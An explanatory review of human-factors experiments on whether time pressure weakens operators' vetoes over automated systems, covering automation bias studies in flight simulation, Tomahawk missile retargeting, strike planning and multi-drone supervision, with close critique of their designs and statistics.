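# Time pressure and automation bias in experiments on operator vetoes

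## What is an operator veto, and how can an experiment show that time pressure weakens it?

An operator veto is a person's power to stop an automated system from carrying out an action it has already selected. Suppose an air-defence computer classifies a radar track as a hostile missile, shows that classification to an operator, and will fire an interceptor in ten seconds unless the operator presses a button. The American Patriot missile system is a familiar example of this arrangement. The launch doesn't require the operator's approval, so the system will fire even if she is unsure, busy, or still reading the display when the ten seconds run out.

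The ten seconds are the decision window, the time from when a recommendation appears until the person can no longer affect it. The default on expiry is what the system does if the window ends without an answer, and here the default is to fire. Human-factors researchers also call the veto management by exception. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it in air traffic control, where some proposals would give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and leave the controller to manage the exceptions. If the interceptor launches only when the operator agrees, the arrangement is called approval, or management by consent. The operator and the display can be the same, but the interceptor now stays on the ground if she doesn't answer. Approval has a decision window too, since the missile will arrive whether or not she has answered.

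*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation that includes both arrangements. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. Approval is level 5, and the veto is level 6, at which the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces this simplified wording from Sheridan (1992).

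### Automation bias and its two errors

A veto protects against the computer's mistakes only if the operator notices them. The main reason to doubt that she will is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for contradictory information, or despite having it. This bias can cause commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation, for example by letting an interceptor launch at an airliner that the computer has mistaken for a missile. It can also cause omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the automation did not report it, for example by overlooking a missile that crosses her screen without a label. A veto offers no protection against omission errors because there is no recommendation to veto.

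Operators can catch a wrong recommendation by verifying it, which means checking it against information that does not come from the recommendation. The air-defence operator could compare the track's speed and height with a flight plan, or call the aircraft by radio. Rereading the computer's label would not count as verification.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited demonstration of both errors in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep the aircraft's symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button whenever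 the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the map and gauges. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail, but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

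The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, or 41%, while the unaided students missed 0.18, or 3%. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, although the map or gauge that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen. Only one student obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Overestimating the aid does not easily explain these errors, because the students on average put its reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%.

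Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but her reported mean of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%. She counted an event as missed only if the student did not respond at all, so pressing the wrong button did not count as a miss. On the 88 ordinary events, where only a correct response counted, the unaided students failed about 18% of the time, so their 3% miss rate on the unannounced events probably makes them look more careful than they were. The 65% rate of obeying the aid has no counterpart in the unaided group, which received no instructions from an aid. Overall, the aid did more good than harm, as students who had it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those who did not.

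The experiment cannot show any effect of time because every student had the same limit on every flight. A gauge in the red zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button. The students also had no veto, because the aid told them what to press but could not press it for them. The 65% that Skitka and her colleagues reported therefore measures neither the effect of deciding quickly nor the failure rate of a veto.

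### What a sound test needs

To test whether time pressure weakens a veto, an experimenter has to vary the decision window. People should see the same recommendations on the same display, sometimes with ten seconds to answer and sometimes with thirty, in random order. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* varied time pressure. Thirty pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances. Each descent contained a conflict: either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation implemented it wrongly. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop what the automation proposed. As the title indicates, the automation needed the pilots' approval, so the result is evidence about checking under time pressure and only indirect evidence about vetoes.

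Some of the recommendations must also be wrong, and the experimenter must count those separately. The agreement rate is the share of all recommendations, right and wrong, that a person follows. It is easy to measure, even in the field when nobody yet knows which recommendations were right, but it is a poor measure of bias. The wrong-advice acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person follows or fails to veto. The invented numbers below show how much the two rates can differ. They assume 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

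| Decision window | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement rate | Wrong-advice acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty seconds | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 65% | 25% |
| Ten seconds, outcome A | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 77% | 25% |
| Ten seconds, outcome B | 64 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 77% | 65% |

The shorter window raises agreement from 65% to 77% in both outcomes. In outcome A, people reject less good advice and still catch 15 of the 20 errors. In outcome B, they catch only seven. If a study reported only agreement, readers could not distinguish the two outcomes and might mistake the improvement in outcome A for a failure of oversight. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) make a related complaint that the word "over-reliance" can imply a mistaken explanation for people's errors, and so lead to remedies, such as more training, that do not address all of the causes.

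It is hard to choose how many recommendations should be wrong. With six wrong instructions per student, as in Skitka's experiment, one lapse changes that student's error rate by 17 percentage points, so the experimenter needs many participants. Making a third or a half of the advice wrong would make these rates more precise, but people would soon learn to distrust the aid, and the results would reveal little about how they use a system that is nearly always right.

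The experiment needs a condition without any aid because people in a hurry make mistakes even without one. Suppose that unaided people, looking at the same 20 cases, choose the same wrong action 4 times when they have thirty seconds and 12 times when they have ten. In outcome B, people with the aid make 5 errors at thirty seconds and 13 at ten, so the aid adds only one error at each time limit. The veto is much weaker at ten seconds, since the operator stops far fewer wrong actions, but automation bias did not weaken it. Teaching operators to be more suspicious of the computer would therefore do little good.

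The experimenter also needs a record of what people checked. An operator who compared the track with the flight plan and then sided with the computer presses the same button, and makes the same commission error, as one who never looked. Software can log which information a person opens and for how long, and an eye tracker can show whether she looked at a gauge before she answered.

Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false message of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

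Skitka tested indirectly whether people fail to look or look and then discount what they see. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and stated how reliable each source was. Each student made 18 choices as the stated reliabilities and the distance to the nearest airport changed. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the choices averaged 0.01. The students as a group therefore showed no preference for the computer when both sources were in plain view, and Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from not looking. That is a reasonable inference, but the two tasks were very different. The students with the written scenario had no joystick to hold and no gauges to watch, and were given the information they would otherwise have had to look for.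 A record of where the simulator students looked would have been better evidence.

Under a veto, silence counts as acceptance. If the window closes while the operator is halfway through checking a wrong recommendation, the system acts and the recommendation is counted as accepted. Under approval, the same unfinished check would count as a refusal. Shortening the window can therefore raise the wrong-advice acceptance rate under a veto even if operators trust the computer no more than before. The experimenter can distinguish operators who ran out of time from those who never meant to check by recording late button presses and unfinished checks. Designers need this distinction because a longer window or a faster check would help the first group but might do nothing for the second.

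### Time pressure, workload and authority

Time pressure is a shortage of time relative to what the task needs. Ten seconds is enough to glance at a gauge, but not to make a radio call that takes twenty. A study that calls its time window short should therefore report how long people take to do the same check when they aren't rushed.

Workload is the number and difficulty of the tasks. It is easily confused with time pressure because extra tasks take time. An experimenter who gives an operator six tracks instead of one to judge within ten seconds has raised the workload and probably created time pressure too. If the operator then misses more errors, the cause could be the lack of time or the effort of switching between tracks, which more time might not reduce. To isolate the effect of time pressure, the experimenter must keep the tasks the same and change only the time allowed. Skitka's students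 worked under a steady load, with a continuous tracking task that took most of their attention, so her experiment did not vary workload either.

The usual wording of level 6 combines the computer's power to act without consent with a limit on the human's time, but a system can have one without the other. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, as Inagaki describes it, instructs pilots to climb or descend, and they are expected to begin within five seconds, but it cannot move the aircraft itself. He places it at level 4, where the computer suggests one action and leaves the rest to the human. A program that deletes old files at midnight unless somebody objects can act without consent, but it gives its users a whole day to veto the deletion. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises the scale more broadly for treating automation and human control as opposite ends of one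 line, and proposes rating them separately so that a design can have a high level of both.

An experiment can separate the effects of time and authority by testing both approval and a veto with windows of ten and thirty seconds. If the shorter window raises the rate at which operators accept wrong advice by about as much under approval as under the veto, the shortage of time is causing the errors regardless of who holds the authority. If the rate rises only under the veto, the more likely cause is what happens by default when time runs out. An experiment that compares only a thirty-second approval with a ten-second veto changes both time and authority, so it can't show which one caused the errors.

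## What did the missile retargeting and strike-planning experiments find?

Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, co-wrote two studies in which people, mostly students, matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to targets with a computer's help. In the first, they redirected missiles in flight. The computer's advice was sometimes wrong, but the experimenters never varied the time available. In the second, participants planned a strike before launch. The experimenters varied the time, but the computer never proposed a plan that broke the rules. So no participant in either study faced clearly wrong advice under a shortened deadline, and none had a veto.

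### Redirecting a missile in flight

A ship can fire a Tomahawk at a target about 1,000 miles away. Cummings explains in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (2004) that controllers could not change the course of older versions after launch, but can send new instructions to the Tactical Tomahawk while it flies. The US Navy also wanted some of these missiles to circle until a target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting. A single strike could involve 128 missiles.

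A controller who learns of such a target has to choose a missile with the right warhead and enough fuel to reach it, and diverting that missile may leave its original target standing. Each missile has its own decision window, which closes once the missile has flown too far away or has too little fuel left to reach the new target. In one sample display, the three suitable missiles had windows of six, nine and ten minutes.

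Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, divided this task into steps to work out which ones the computer should take over. When the computer performs a step, the controller doesn't learn what she would have learned by doing it herself. They warned that if the computer has already compared the missiles and picked one, the controller lacks the knowledge she needs to judge that choice and may accept it even if it is wrong, whether her role is to approve it or to veto it. This could plausibly explain how a veto fails, but their experiment did not test it because the computer only gave advice.

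### The experiment with ranked recommendations

Seventy undergraduates at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half, and the 64 who passed a quiz on the display took part in the experiment. Each did two trials, about five minutes apart. An experimenter described the situation aloud while a projector showed a map of the missiles and targets. Each student also had a printed table, the decision matrix, with a row for every missile and a column for every target. A number in a cell gave the time left to send that missile to that target, and an empty cell meant the missile could not go there. The student circled an answer while a classmate timed the response with a stopwatch.

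In one of the two trials, the matrix also showed a circle beside each of the three candidate missiles. The blacker the circle, the better the computer's formula rated the missile. The formula used the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling. For half of the students the top recommendation was wrong, because they had intelligence that the formula could not include. Judging from Cummings and Guerlain's discussion of the task, such intelligence might be a warning that another target will probably appear soon, which could be a reason to hold back the missile that looks best now.

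Students answered significantly faster with the recommendations than without them (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The effect was large (partial η² = .374, where .14 conventionally counts as large), although Cummings and Guerlain do not report how many seconds the students saved. Wrong advice did not slow the students down, as it probably would have if many of them had noticed that the intelligence contradicted the ranking and had stopped to think about it.

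The recommendations had no significant overall effect on accuracy (p = .222). This overall result combines students who had right advice with students who had wrong advice, so opposite effects could cancel out. For example, if the aid raised accuracy from 70% to 85% when it was right and lowered it to 55% when it was wrong, the overall figure could stay at 70%. When Cummings and Guerlain compared the two groups, they found more wrong answers among the students with wrong advice (p = .024).

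This second result has several problems as a measure of automation bias. The students with wrong advice also had a harder problem, since they had to combine the matrix with a piece of intelligence that changed the answer. Some of them would probably have made mistakes without any advice, and the experimenters report no comparison with students who had the same intelligence but no recommendations. The experimenters also counted only right and wrong answers. With three candidate missiles, a student could reject the computer's recommendation and still circle the wrong one, so the error rate is not quite the rate at which students accepted wrong advice.

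The statistical test is doubtful too. Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which compares two answers from the same person. It suits the comparison between trials with and without recommendations, because every student did both. But each student had only one trial with recommendations, so comparing right with wrong advice meant comparing two separate groups of 32. A test for separate groups could give a different p-value. Cummings and Guerlain caution that their accuracy results do not establish cause and effect, and conclude only that the results "suggest that the aid induces a bias".

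The larger gap in the evidence on vetoes is that nobody varied the decision window. The times in the matrix were printed numbers that did not count down, and Cummings and Guerlain report no deadline for the students' answers. Nothing happened by default if a student hesitated, unlike in a separate simulation that gave operators 30 seconds to veto. The participants were also students with an hour and a half of practice. Trained controllers might have checked the ranking more carefully, or trusted it more after seeing it work many times.

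### Why the designers filtered the missiles but did not rank them

Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next version of the display should find the candidate missiles automatically but let the controller choose among them without recommendations. Finding candidates means applying fixed rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel to reach the target, and checking this by hand for 128 missiles would waste the controller's time. But choosing among them requires judging which missile can best be spared, which may depend on facts the computer doesn't have. Cummings and Guerlain also cited an experiment on aircraft icing, from which Sarter and Schroeder had concluded that displays should present information and not recommend actions unless the recommendations are perfectly reliable.

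This was a cautious choice for a weapon that had no experienced users yet, and the researchers planned to reconsider recommendations after watching people use a more realistic prototype. The experiment supports only part of this choice. Both versions of the printed matrix had already filtered the missiles, so the results cannot show whether filtering is safe. If the computer wrongly left a cell empty, the controller could overlook a usable missile, which would be an omission error.

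Removing the ranking also gives up speed, the one clear benefit found in the experiment. A controller with nine minutes probably has time to compare three missiles herself. With twenty seconds, she might not finish, and a correct answer that came too late would be no more useful than a wrong one.

### Losing time to other tasks

Cummings tested a realistic two-screen version of the display with 42 Navy participants. It included a chat box where they received status reports, orders and questions. She had repeatedly told them that redirecting missiles was their top priority and answering questions in the chat box their lowest, but many answered all their messages before turning to an urgent retargeting problem.

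Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert about a new target. Chatty people tended to have lower performance scores (r = −0.292, p = .008). The size of this relationship is uncertain, partly because the score included decision time, so a late start could lower it even when the choice was good. A correlation of that size among 42 people would also give a p-value of about .06, which suggests that the analysis counted each person more than once. Cummings had not planned this analysis and called it exploratory.

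Still, the behaviour matters for vetoes because it shows that operators may not spend the whole decision window on the decision. An operator who spent all of a ten-second window finishing a message would have no chance to veto. The simulation tested neither wrong recommendations nor different decision windows, so it does not show whether such an operator would accept more bad advice.

### What the retargeting experiment cannot show about time pressure

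Writers on automation bias often cite a different 2004 paper by Cummings, on time-critical decision aids, for the claim that time pressure makes the bias worse. Cummings cites it this way herself in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), where she writes that automation bias is "particularly problematic" when people need a computer's help with large problems under time pressure, as in military command. She also discusses the Patriot's ten-second veto as a practical example. The claim may well be true, but the retargeting experiment cannot support it, because it had no condition with less time. The students who saw recommendations answered faster, but they chose to, and someone who answers quickly because the answer looks obvious is in a different position from someone who wants to check but doesn't have time.

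The same article overstates another result. Cummings writes that the aided students in Skitka's flight experiment "almost always followed" the wrong instructions, but on average they followed about two-thirds of them.

### Planning a strike with 90 seconds left

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, which Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues presented at an aviation psychology symposium in April 2009, reports an experiment that varied how much time participants had. They used StrikeView, a program for assigning missiles on several ships to a list of missions before launch. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, requirements the experimenters called hard constraints. Participants also had to make the plan as good as possible by covering the most important missions, choosing missiles with a high probability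 of hitting, and favouring ships due back in port soon. There were more missions than missiles, so every plan left some missions uncovered.

Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or ask the computer for a complete plan, which they could then change. The computer's plan always met the hard constraints but was usually not the best one available, and the experimenters explained this during training.

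Eighteen people took part, mostly from MIT, but software faults left usable data from only 16. Each earned $10 and could win a $60 gift certificate for the best performance. Everyone did two scenarios, in random order. In the calm scenario they had five minutes, which earlier trials had shown to be comfortable. The hurried scenario began in the same way, but after three and a half minutes a message from headquarters reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving participants 90 seconds to revise the plan.

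Participants asked for automated plans more often in the hurried scenario. Boussemart and colleagues sorted each scenario by whether the participant had asked for a plan never, once, or at least twice, and estimated that time pressure doubled the odds of being in a higher category (p = .01, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). This does not mean that participants made twice as many requests. If half of them had asked for at least one plan in the calm scenario, doubling the odds from one to one to two to one would raise that share to two-thirds. Across the confidence interval, the share could be anywhere from 54% to 77%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

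Participants did not make significantly worse plans in the hurried scenario. They also did not work significantly differently, at least in the three sequences of actions that made up about 85% of what they did, such as browsing the missiles, selecting one and assigning it. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to harm performance, or that the computer's extra help made up for it. With only 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

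### More work as well as less time

The change of orders gave the participants a second planning task as well as a deadline, which makes the increase in calls to the computer hard to interpret. Someone who always lets the computer produce a first draft would call it once in the calm scenario, which requires one plan, and twice in the hurried scenario, which requires two, without relying on it any more than before. Such participants could account for some of the increase.

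Boussemart and colleagues checked whether one scenario had been harder from the start. They found no significant difference between the scenarios in the number of calls during the first three and a half minutes, so the increase probably came from the change of orders. But this check cannot separate the effect of the shorter time from that of the additional work. To do that, the experimenters would have needed to send the new orders in both scenarios and allow 90 seconds for the revision in one and, say, five minutes in the other.

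The experiment also did not measure whether people accepted errors. The automated plan always met the hard constraints, so accepting it could never send a missile with the wrong warhead and could at worst result in a less effective plan. Using the computer more may therefore have been a sensible response to a shortage of time. The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario considered the computer's plan good enough, asked for it after the new orders arrived, and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. A researcher who counted only requests for the computer's plan would record this as greater reliance on automation, even though the participant had reviewed the plan and improved it.

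Other participants did not use the computer's help when they could have. Several said afterwards that they should have asked it for a new plan when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Some refused to use it at all because they did not know how its algorithm worked and expected to do better by hand. The experimenters thought that more training might have changed this behaviour. Although these remarks come from a small group, they suggest that time pressure can stop people from using a computer's help as well as encourage them to use it.

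In StrikeView, people who froze did not get the computer's plan. Under a veto, freezing would count as accepting it, so the rise in calls cannot predict how often operators would let a bad plan go ahead.

### Evidence from military personnel

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication, and the participants in both were mostly students. *Black Box Warfare*, a much larger recent study of military personnel, found the opposite tendency, according to its abstract as quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that helps select military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's output reduced this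 reluctance.

This is a reason not to assume that soldiers would accept a wrong ranking as readily as the Virginia students may have. But the students circled a missile on paper in a classroom exercise, while the Israeli participants considered strikes that could kill bystanders, and people may well examine a recommendation more closely when following it could do such harm. The abstract that Schneier quotes describes no comparison of deadlines, so the soldiers might be less reluctant if they had only a few seconds to answer.

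## What happens when the system will act unless the operator objects?

In the missile studies, the computer never acted on its own. Other researchers have given people a real veto over simulated drones, which fired or changed course at the end of the decision window unless the operator objected. These operators let some wrong actions through, but so did people who fired the weapons by hand. Requiring approval led to better results than a veto in one study but made no consistent difference in the next. Only one experiment compared a veto with approval at both longer and shorter windows, and in that experiment people with a veto performed worse when the window was shorter.

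### Thirty seconds to stop a drone from firing

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets. At each target, a drone had to arm its weapon and fire within a set period. The operator watched the schedule, steered drones around new threats, answered commanders' questions in a chat box, and could ask permission to postpone an attack.

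The participants were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel with experience of drones, aircraft or the military. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one quiet and one busy, in random order. The quiet session had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a change of orders, and the busy session had 13, which came in groups of two or three within a minute.

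Each participant used one of four displays. The "manual" display listed the schedule as a table of text, and the "passive" display showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The "active" display also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested which attacks to postpone. With these three displays, the operator had to arm and fire every weapon herself. With the "super-active" display, the computer did both once a drone was at its assigned target within the permitted time. A box appeared beside the drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, and the operator could use it to veto the action.

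With nineteen targets, the operator saw about 38 of these boxes in half an hour and should have let nearly all of them pass. She had little reason to examine a box closely unless she remembered that something about its target had changed.

### Who attacked the wrong targets?

The veto mattered when commanders withdrew a target during the mission. A red message in the chat box and a sound announced the change, according to *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer account of the same experiment. If a drone attacked the target anyway, the experimenters counted a commission error. The quiet session had two opportunities for this error and the busy session had three, but a participant faced them only if she had brought the right drone to the target.

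Participants wrongly destroyed one target in the quiet session and seven in the busy session (p = .034). The busy session included one extra opportunity for this error, but that explains only a little of the increase. If everyone had faced every opportunity, the error rate would still have risen from 4% (1 in 24) to 19% (7 in 36). These figures combine all four displays, so they measure the effect of workload on operators in general. The veto window was up to 30 seconds in both sessions, so the effect of shortening it was not tested.

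Still, the busy session shows how easily an operator could miss a window of that length. Mitchell and colleagues found that most of the time drones spent waiting, 63% in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one, arose because the operator did not realise that a drone needed her. One overloaded participant left a drone circling at a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed. Such a lapse only wastes time when a drone cannot fire without a command, but under a veto, almost ten 30-second windows could have passed before he noticed.

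Cummings and Mitchell conclude that people with the veto showed "evidence of automation bias". They report that these participants destroyed more wrong targets than those with the passive or active display, and suggest that the participants were content to let the computer fire without checking the latest orders. But the differences among the four displays were far from significant (p = .878). Only three people used each display, so the three with a veto had at most nine opportunities for error between them in the busy session.

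The results for the manual display are a bigger problem for this conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues list it and the veto as the two worst displays for wrongful attacks. People who used the manual display had to arm and fire each weapon by hand, so they cannot have made their mistakes by failing to stop a computer. But their display listed the next action due for each drone, which may have prompted some of them to fire. They may also have missed the message, or forgotten it by the time the drone arrived, and people with the veto could have made mistakes for the same reasons.

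Cummings and Mitchell also report that the veto group had the best grasp of the current situation. Complacency would be a natural explanation if these operators understood what was happening and still let the wrong weapons go. Cummings and Mitchell say the awareness scores came from answers in the chat box. However, Mitchell and colleagues give the same p-values for ratings by an expert observer, and explain that they dropped the chat answers because the two measures disagreed. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, add that the observer's scale included how long drones waited at targets and how many targets the participant missed. A computer that fires promptly reduces both, so the scores may reflect the computer's efficiency as much as the operator's understanding.

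The software recorded every mouse click, but in analyzing the wrongful attacks, Cummings and Mitchell only counted them. Their analysis does not show whether an operator ignored the box or was rereading her orders when the drone fired.

### What the veto gained

Drones did spend less time waiting for attention with the veto than with the manual display (p = .022). The differences from the active display (p = .053) and the passive display (p = .078) were in the same direction but not significant. In the busy session, people with the veto also scored better overall than people with the active display (p = .032), though not significantly better than the other two groups.

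The veto did not free as much of the operators' attention as the designers had expected. People with the veto answered questions in the chat box about as slowly as people with the manual display. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators who do not carry out the attacks themselves have to work harder to keep track of them. If so, designers should not assume that an operator with a veto has plenty of attention left for checking.

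Cummings and Mitchell recommend caution about using vetoes for weapons and consider them more suitable for missions such as reconnaissance. The advice is reasonable given the harm a wrongful attack would do, but their experiment does not show that the veto made such attacks more likely.

### Why this was not a comparison with approval

The operators without a veto had to start each attack themselves by following a set of procedures, which may have made them think about the target in a way that pressing "yes" to approve a proposed attack would not. To compare the veto with approval, the researchers would have needed a display on which the computer proposed each attack and waited for consent.

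Cummings and Mitchell treated the active display as the closest equivalent to approval, and operators using it had the worst scores in the busy session. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) later cited this work as evidence that performance can fall dramatically under approval when workload rises. But the computer's suggestions on the active display concerned the schedule, not whether to fire.

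The display also highlighted possible clashes 15 minutes ahead as prominently as those about to happen, although the distant predictions were much less certain. Participants kept asking to postpone attacks, even close to the deadline, when a request had almost no chance of success. A postponement could also make the drone late for its next targets. Cummings and colleagues redesigned the display so that operators could see how a postponement would affect the rest of a drone's schedule. This seems the right remedy. Given the display's faults, the poor scores are weak evidence against approval.

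### When approval did better, and when it did not

Heath Ruff and his colleagues compared approval with a veto in two studies, which McCarley and Wickens summarise in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. In the first, which Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published in 2002, participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones on preprogrammed routes. They had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one while avoiding enemy fire. Some participants managed the mission's events without help. Others had an aid that needed their approval to act, or one that acted unless they vetoed it. The aid was right either always or 95% of the time.

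Participants destroyed the most enemy targets per missile fired when the aid needed their approval. With a veto, they did about as well as people who had no aid. When the aid was right only 95% of the time, participants were more likely to detect its false alarms if it needed their approval than if they had a veto. They also rated their awareness of the situation higher when the aid needed their approval, and gave especially low ratings when they had a veto over an imperfect aid.

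This is the most direct evidence that people catch fewer errors with a veto than with approval, but it has at least two possible explanations. People may examine each proposal more carefully when they must answer every one. Or they may be equally careful under both arrangements, and approval may look better only because the aid does not act if they haven't finished checking, whereas under a veto it goes ahead.

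When the aid was imperfect, participants also rated their workload higher under approval than under the veto. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues worry that someone supervising many drones could become overloaded if she had to approve every action.

Ruff and a different group of colleagues ran another experiment in 2004, with two or four drones. This time the aid recommended what to do about images from the drones' cameras and proposed new routes. Participants also had to respond to unidentified aircraft and monitor a status indicator. The aid was right on either 75% or 98% of the images, and on either 75% or 100% of the routes. Under the veto, the computer acted on an image after 40 seconds and on a route after 15 seconds.

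In this experiment, McCarley and Wickens report no consistent difference between approval and the veto. One possible reason is that the veto windows were too long. Participants often carried out the recommendation themselves before the computer could, and they did so more often with two drones than with four. An operator who always answers in time does much the same work under both arrangements, since she reviews each recommendation and accepts or rejects it. The default affects only the recommendations she leaves unanswered when the window closes. A veto with a long window can therefore work almost like approval, as long as the operator isn't too busy to use it.

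The aid's accuracy may also have mattered. People have good reason to check every recommendation from an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time, whoever has the final say, and participants did report less trust in the less accurate aid. But low accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiment also included an aid that was right 98% or 100% of the time.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite both the 2002 and the 2004 study as showing that approval is better than a veto, while Cummings and Mitchell describe the 2004 study as finding no difference. They may disagree because the 2004 paper contains a second experiment, whose result was less favourable to the veto.

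### Shortening the veto window

In that second experiment, Ruff and colleagues varied the time limit and again compared approval with a veto. Participants all supervised four drones and had either 40 or 15 seconds for each image and either 15 or 10 seconds for each route. This is close to the design needed to separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of whether the system acts when time runs out.

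With the shorter limits, people with a veto rated their workload higher and performed worse on both tasks. They also completed the tasks faster than people in any other condition, which McCarley and Wickens take as a sign that they felt time pressure. The computer acted before they did more often than with the longer limits. When the computer needed approval to act, participants rated their workload about the same whether the limit was long or short.

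The most natural interpretation is that a deadline causes more trouble when the computer acts at the end of it, but this is uncertain. For the comparison under approval, McCarley and Wickens report only the participants' ratings, so the shorter limit may have hurt performance there too.

The veto group's speed is also hard to interpret. If the experimenters counted the tasks that the computer finished, a 15-second limit would lower the average time simply because no image could take longer than that.

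The worse performance also doesn't show that people trusted the computer more. Suppose an aid makes 40 recommendations, 30 right and 10 wrong. The 75% accuracy matches some of Ruff's conditions, but the other numbers are invented. An operator with time to answer all 40 accepts the right ones and corrects 8 of the wrong ones, so 38 outcomes are correct. With a shorter window, half of the recommendations, 15 right and 5 wrong, take effect before she can answer. She is as careful as before with the other 20 and corrects 4 of the 5 errors among them, so 34 outcomes are correct.

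Now only 34 outcomes are correct, and her rate of accepting wrong advice has risen from 20% to 60%, although her judgement hasn't changed. Ruff's participants may have had the same problem, since the computer acted for them more often when the window was short.

### How long a check takes

Whether ten seconds is too short for a route depends on how long people need to check one. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes later experiments for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, participants supervised one or three drones and planned routes with different amounts of help from a computer. They took longer at the high level of automation because they spent time verifying the suggestions of an imperfect aid.

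The result shows that people will sometimes check a computer's work when they have the opportunity, and that checking can take longer than doing more of the work themselves. The experimenters compared levels of automation, not time limits, so the result does not show what these people would have done with less time. A designer who based a veto window on how quickly people accept a route would probably leave them too little time to check it.

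Ruff and Calhoun also describe two experiments in which participants assigned tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. In the first, participants worked faster when both steps had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Similar levels again gave better results in the second experiment, which had a heavier workload. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference partly to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set up.

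Mode errors could be especially harmful in a system that uses approval for some actions and a veto for others. An operator who believes the computer is waiting for her approval has no reason to hurry. If she sets aside a doubtful recommendation to check later, the computer might carry it out before she realizes she had to veto it.

### Approval can fail as well

Operators who must approve a plan may still accept it without checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe work by Dunlap and others (2006) on a system that proposed plans for unmanned combat aircraft. Operators could accept a plan, reject it or submit their own, and a plan did not go ahead if they did nothing. In one experiment, the operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation the aircraft destroyed more objects that were not targets.

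Airline pilots have made similar mistakes. The Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001) had to approve the automation's actions, but this did not protect them from the effects of time pressure.

Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, offers some reasons why pilots might agree to a bad proposal. To recognise one, a pilot has to predict what the automation will do, and Olson cites research in which most of the pilots surveyed had been surprised by their automation. Some pilots do not understand the system well enough to do so. Others have learned the relevant fact but fail to recall it when they need it, particularly for rarely used procedures. A pilot may also be mistaken about the autopilot's mode, and the same entry can have very different effects in different modes.

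Olson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to program a descent at an angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted their entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. The crew had given the instruction themselves, so a request for their consent might not have helped unless it had made clear what the aircraft was about to do. Working this out takes time, which could be one reason the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment missed more conflicts when they had to hurry.

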